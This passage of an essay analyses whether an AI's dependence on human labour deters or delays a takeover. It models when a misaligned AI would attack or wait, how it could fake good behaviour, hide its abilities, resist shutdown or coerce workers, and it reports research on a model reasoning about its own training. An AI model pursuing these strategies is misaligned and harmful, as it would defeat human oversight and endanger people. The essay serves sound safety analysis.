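Voters have been much more hostile. On November 3, 2026, they sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents' complaints included utility bills, water use and air pollution.

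These votes show that the public can defeat a rich industry, but they were about whether and where to build data centers, not who should work in them. A data center that one town rejects may be built in another town or country with fewer conditions. Towns that want a data center could bargain over staffing, since a common complaint is that such expensive buildings create few permanent jobs. A town could make its permit depend on a minimum crew and a breaker that the crew can open by hand. An owner in a hurry to build might well agree, because wages are a small part of a data center's costs.

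## Whether dependence on people deters a takeover or delays it

If governments overcame these problems and kept people running power plants, chip factories and data centers, a misaligned AI would need those people to keep operating, so it would have a reason not to attack them. This might deter an attack permanently or only delay it, depending on how soon the AI expects to manage without people and what people do in the meantime.

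### Why killing everyone could be suicide

AI Impacts starts from a scenario in which everyone on Earth dies in the same second. Even then, the AI would not have won, because power plants would stop as parts broke and nobody replaced them. AI Impacts estimates that an AI processor lasts about five to seven years, after which the AI would need new ones and nobody would be alive to run the supply chain that makes them.

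The AI might work out how to do those jobs itself. But AI Impacts argues that the AI could be confident of this only after testing the whole chain, and that otherwise it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as a person's would not be enough, since most people have such hands and cannot make chips. Testing would also alert people, because it is much easier to detect an AI running its own chip factory than one lying about its goals.

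Alexey Turchin, who writes about the risk of human extinction, similarly argued that an AI wanting to rule a world without people would first have to build machinery that could run without them. Other countries might notice the buildup and attack, unless the AI had invented microscopic self-replicating machines. In his scenario, the AI secretly gains control of one country through human politicians, then spends about a year having robots build more robots. It is most vulnerable during that year, because an airstrike or a power cut could still stop its few data centers.

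The argument that dependence on people deters a takeover relies on three assumptions. The AI must have long-term goals, or it would have little reason to care whether it survived. It must know what it needs, because an AI that wrongly believed it could run a power grid without people might kill everyone and then shut down. And it must be unable to replace willing workers with robots or with people working under threat.

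### When an AI would wait

A simple model shows how dependence could affect the choice. Suppose a misaligned AI can attack now or in ten years, and either attack has a 50% chance of seizing control. If it attacks now, it has only a 10% chance of then surviving without willing workers, so its chance of lasting success is 5%:

0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

After ten years, robots can do all the work. But each year there is a chance *h* that people discover the AI's goals and correct it, by retraining it or shutting it down. Its chance of success if it waits is:

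0.5 × (1 − h)¹⁰

If *h* is 5%, waiting gives the AI a 30% chance, so it waits. If *h* is 30%, waiting gives it only a 1.4% chance, so it attacks now despite poor odds. It switches from waiting to attacking when *h* reaches about 21%.

| Yearly chance of correction | Chance of success if the AI waits | What the AI does | Chance that it seizes control | Chance that it keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
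| 0% | 50% | Waits | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 30% | Waits | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 17% | Waits | 17% | 17% |
| 20% | 5.4% | Waits | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 30% | 1.4% | Attacks now | 50% | 5% |

An AI that did not depend on people could attack at once, with a 50% chance of lasting success. In the first row, dependence delays the takeover by ten years without making it less likely. In the next three rows, dependence protects people because they use the delay to find and correct misalignment.

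The 5% in the last row understates the danger. In 45% of cases, the AI seizes control and then fails because it has no workers. People might recover if it seized control by taking over computers, but its failure would not help them if it had killed everyone. So people could be much worse off with a 30% chance of correction than with a 20% chance.

They could reduce this danger by making the AI more dependent on people. If its chance of surviving without willing workers were 1%, it would keep waiting until *h* reached about 37%. If the chance were 50%, it would attack once *h* passed about 7%.

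The AI acts on its own estimates, which may be wrong. If it believed it had an 80% chance of surviving without people, it would give an immediate attack a 40% chance of success, and would attack even when *h* was only 5%. Officials who threaten to shut down misaligned AI but rarely detect it could also provoke an attack without making correction more likely.

A very long wait could also provoke an attack. At 5% a year, the AI would wait for robots only if it expected them within about 45 years. Lee's median forecast for self-sufficient AI was 50 years, so an AI that agreed with him might attack immediately.

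In practice, dependence would probably fall gradually, and the AI could choose any moment. Suppose *h* is 20% and the AI's chance of surviving without willing workers reaches 50% after five years. An attack then has an 8.2% chance of lasting success, which is better than attacking now or waiting the full ten years:

0.8⁵ × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.082

All these figures are invented, and *h* is especially hard to estimate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that experts disagree about whether people would probably detect a misaligned AI before it took control.

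### Ruling people instead of killing them

An AI could take over and still keep its human workforce. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defined the catastrophe that worried him as AI systems permanently disempowering humanity, which need not involve extinction. He put the chance of this by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people could permanently lose control but stay alive and even prosper.

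Such an AI could pay or threaten people to maintain its machines, and many of those it paid might not know who was really employing them. If this gave it a 50% chance of staying in control after an immediate attack, its overall chance of success would rise from 5% to 25%.

AI Impacts replies that the AI would have to get the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, which is much harder than persuading a small group it had chosen. People who work under threat can also hide faults, work slowly or sabotage equipment, so the AI would need other people or robots to watch them.

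How much protection this gives depends on whether the AI needs every crew or only one of them. Suppose there are 20 crews and each has a 90% chance of refusing to help. If the AI needs all 20, it has almost no chance. If any one of them will do, there is an 88% chance that at least one agrees:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Mohseni (2026) reaches a similar result about bargaining in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. If an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the work. People therefore need to control a scarce task jointly, for instance through a union or an agreement between governments. The bargaining power then belongs to whoever controls the task, and everyone else has to rely on that group's goodwill.

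Mohseni's model also shows how dependence could keep people alive but not well off. Suppose an AI that cares nothing for people could produce 70% as much without them. Their cooperation is worth 30% of its output, so the AI would give up at most 30% of the world's resources to keep them cooperating. If AI has made those resources five times as productive in human hands, then in Mohseni's formula people need a fifth of them to live as well as they did before AI. An agreement can provide that fifth only while the AI could produce less than 80% as much without people.

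If it had a strong enough bargaining position, even an AI that depended entirely on people would pay them only enough to keep them working, and they could end up poorer than before AI.

### Rebuilding after an attack

AI Impacts may overstate what an AI would need when it says the AI would have to test the whole supply chain. An AI could kill everyone before it had a working chip factory if it was confident enough that it could build one before its existing chips ran out. A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it overlooked partial solutions an AI would look for.

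The AI would inherit a lot of equipment. At the 9% yearly failure rate implied by Meta's training run, a tenth of its chips would still work after about 24 years, although older chips would probably fail faster. With most other electricity customers gone, it would need only a small part of the supply, and some solar panels last for decades. It could strip cars and factories for robot parts. It might also make chips by slower, simpler methods that are too expensive for companies today.

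But the AI would first have to keep its power and cooling running. Each robot would also wear out while building others, so the AI would be much safer starting with a thousand robots than with one.

The chance of failure adds up quickly over many tasks. Suppose rebuilding requires ten essential steps, such as keeping the grid running, mining metals and making motors. If the AI has a 90% chance of managing each one, and the chances are independent, it has only a 35% chance of managing all ten:

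0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

At 99% per step, its chance rises to 90%. Reaching that level of confidence would probably require practice that people could see.

### Behaving well until robots can do the work

A patient AI could get robots built openly by helping companies design them, and companies would buy them to save money. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that misaligned AI systems could fake good behavior during and after training to gain power later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that an AI might stop pretending once people relied on its services so heavily that they would willingly give up control.

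An AI deterred by its dependence on people might recommend automation to end that dependence. Its recommendations might also be sound business advice, so they would not reveal its motive. Owners should be wary of letting an AI system decide which human jobs to remove, even if it has given good advice for years.

Testing might not expose an AI that hides its abilities. Mohseni considers what happens if people stop any AI they find to be highly capable. The AI then gains by hiding its abilities if it loses less by hiding them than the value it places on continuing, multiplied by the chance that testers miss the deception. If continuing is worth 100 to the AI and testers catch the deception 80% of the time, the AI gains as long as it loses less than 20 by hiding. A well-meaning AI that values continuing has the same incentive, so hiding its abilities does not prove that an AI has bad goals.

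Mohseni recommends that people consider more than capability when deciding whether to stop an AI, and that they monitor how much of its labor, chips and power still requires people. AI Impacts has a good reply to the objection, which is that people can see robots, factories and mines even though an AI's goals may be hard to see.

Detecting a misaligned system also has to lead to a large enough penalty. In another part of Mohseni's model, AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep. If well-behaved systems leave 20% of their resources to people, a system that keeps everything has an advantage. If monitors catch half of these selfish systems, they must take away at least 40% of what each one has to stop them spreading:

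0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

If the monitors are AI systems from the population they monitor, they become less reliable as selfish systems spread through it. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside it.

Once robots had replaced people, an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to keep paying them. Mohseni compares people in this position to horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The researcher Matthew Barnett, however, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people could keep what they have if the AI wanted none of it. But an AI with goals it could never fully satisfy would probably compete with people for land, energy and materials.

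### Attacking early out of fear

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a possible security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. People fear that AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI expects them to shut it down. The AI could also feel threatened by the prospect of being replaced by a newer model that might not share its goals.

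Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would gain by fighting. Time passes in steps, and the AI earns one unit of reward for each step it keeps running. It is far-sighted, so it values a reward one step later at 99% as much. If it cooperates, it faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, and its expected future is worth about 50 units:

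1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

If it seizes control immediately, it earns nothing in the first step but runs without any risk of shutdown afterwards. That is worth 99 units before it pays for the fight:

0.99 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 99

The AI therefore attacks unless it would lose more than about 49 units by fighting, so even a small risk of shutdown makes a patient AI dangerous.

But Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI then keeps running without human help. Dependence changes the result a great deal. With the 5% chance of lasting success in the earlier model, an attack would be worth only about 5 units:

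0.05 × 99 ≈ 5

In Saklakov's model, cooperating would be about ten times better for the AI than fighting. Even if the AI lost nothing in the fight itself, it would need a chance of lasting success above about 51% to prefer attacking. But the model lets the AI choose only between fighting now and never fighting, so it does not show whether the AI would cooperate until robots were ready and then attack.

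People could make waiting more attractive by offering a misaligned AI something if it accepts correction. Suppose a corrected AI still got a tenth of what it could gain from a takeover, perhaps because people agreed to pursue a harmless part of its original goals. If *h* is 30%, waiting would then be worth about 0.11, more than the 0.05 it could expect from attacking now:

0.014 + 0.972 × 0.1 ≈ 0.11

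Both sides would have to trust the offer. The AI might doubt that people would keep their word, and people have reason to doubt an AI that is growing stronger. Mohseni shows that people may halt such an AI even when both sides would be better off if it kept running, because it cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it has more power. He recommends setting up ways to bind AI systems to future terms before people lose the ability to stop them.

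Some legal scholars propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that peaceful trade benefits both sides. Mohseni points out that the AI's gains from trade shrink to nothing as it stops needing people. By then, other AI systems might have to enforce the contracts, and people would depend on those systems being well disposed towards them.

### AI without long-term goals

The prospect of running out of electricity will not deter an AI that does not care about the future. AI Impacts accepts this but replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seize power. Saklakov's formula supports the reply. If the AI values a reward half as much when it comes one step later, cooperating is worth about 2 units and seizing control is worth 1, even if the AI loses nothing in the fight.

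Some destructive goals do not require the AI to survive. AI Impacts compares this with people who commit murder and then kill themselves. An AI might also do catastrophic damage on the orders of someone who wanted that damage. Reserving jobs for people would not deter the AI in either case, although an override might let people stop it in time.

There is limited evidence that AI systems consider the effects of their actions beyond the current task. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, reviewed transcripts of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally considered how its actions would shape future models. For example, it reasoned that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later.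 The tests did not mention training or future models, and the researchers were not trying to prompt this reasoning.

GLM-5.3 seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the behavior developed from elaborate reasoning during training about how to earn rewards. OpenAI reports similar reasoning in an internal model, which sometimes avoided behavior that training might reinforce and sometimes went ahead anyway. In some cases, it produced requests to leave its output out of training.

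These findings are relevant to only one of the three assumptions behind deterrence. A model can consider how training will change its successors without having stable long-term goals. The findings also do not show that either model understood its need for power plants and repair crews, or that it was considering a takeover.

An AI's ability to plan far enough ahead to be deterred could also make deterrence less useful. Højmark and Newman warn that a misaligned model could use such reasoning about the future to behave well in training so that its goals survive. An AI with this ability may also be able to hide until it no longer needs people, which would lower the chance that people correct it in any given year.

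### Whether people could afford to stop working

Dependence on people may deter an AI less if its takeover would leave them alive. Killing everyone would end the work the AI depends on, but survivors would have to choose to stop working, and the AI might expect them to keep working.

Sienicki and Sienicki explain that people might hesitate to switch off an AI system that finance, medicine and electricity rely on, because doing so could cause great harm. An organization might keep the legal right and physical means to stop the system but have no workable alternative to it. Withdrawing labor raises the same problem, since power-station crews who walked out to cut off an AI's electricity would also cut off hospitals and homes.

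One advantage of a walkout over an off switch is that people do not have to find every copy of the AI. If enough crews stopped work at power stations and chip factories, every copy that relied on them would eventually be disrupted. But a walkout would also harm well-behaved AI systems and their users. Technicians at a single data center could target the AI more precisely if they knew where it was running.

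False alarms would make people more reluctant. Suppose 20 of every 21 warnings are false, and each shutdown costs $50 billion. Stopping one real takeover would then cost about $1 trillion:

21 × 50 = 1,050

That is about 1% of the world's yearly economic output, which would be a low price for preventing a permanent takeover. But a technician or manager responding to any one warning would see a 95% chance that it was false. After several false alarms, even people who supported the policy might ignore the next warning.

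Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, people who keep the necessary skills, and tested procedures for switching over. If these cut the cost of a shutdown from $50 billion to $5 billion, the same number of false alarms would cost about $100 billion.

Shutdown drills, such as the proposed 72 hours without AI, would show whether people could credibly threaten to withdraw their labor. A city could switch off the AI in one service at a time and check that its hospitals, payments and water still worked. If a service failed, the city could fix it before relying more heavily on AI. An AI system watching the drills would also learn which services people could run without it and which ones had to keep running.
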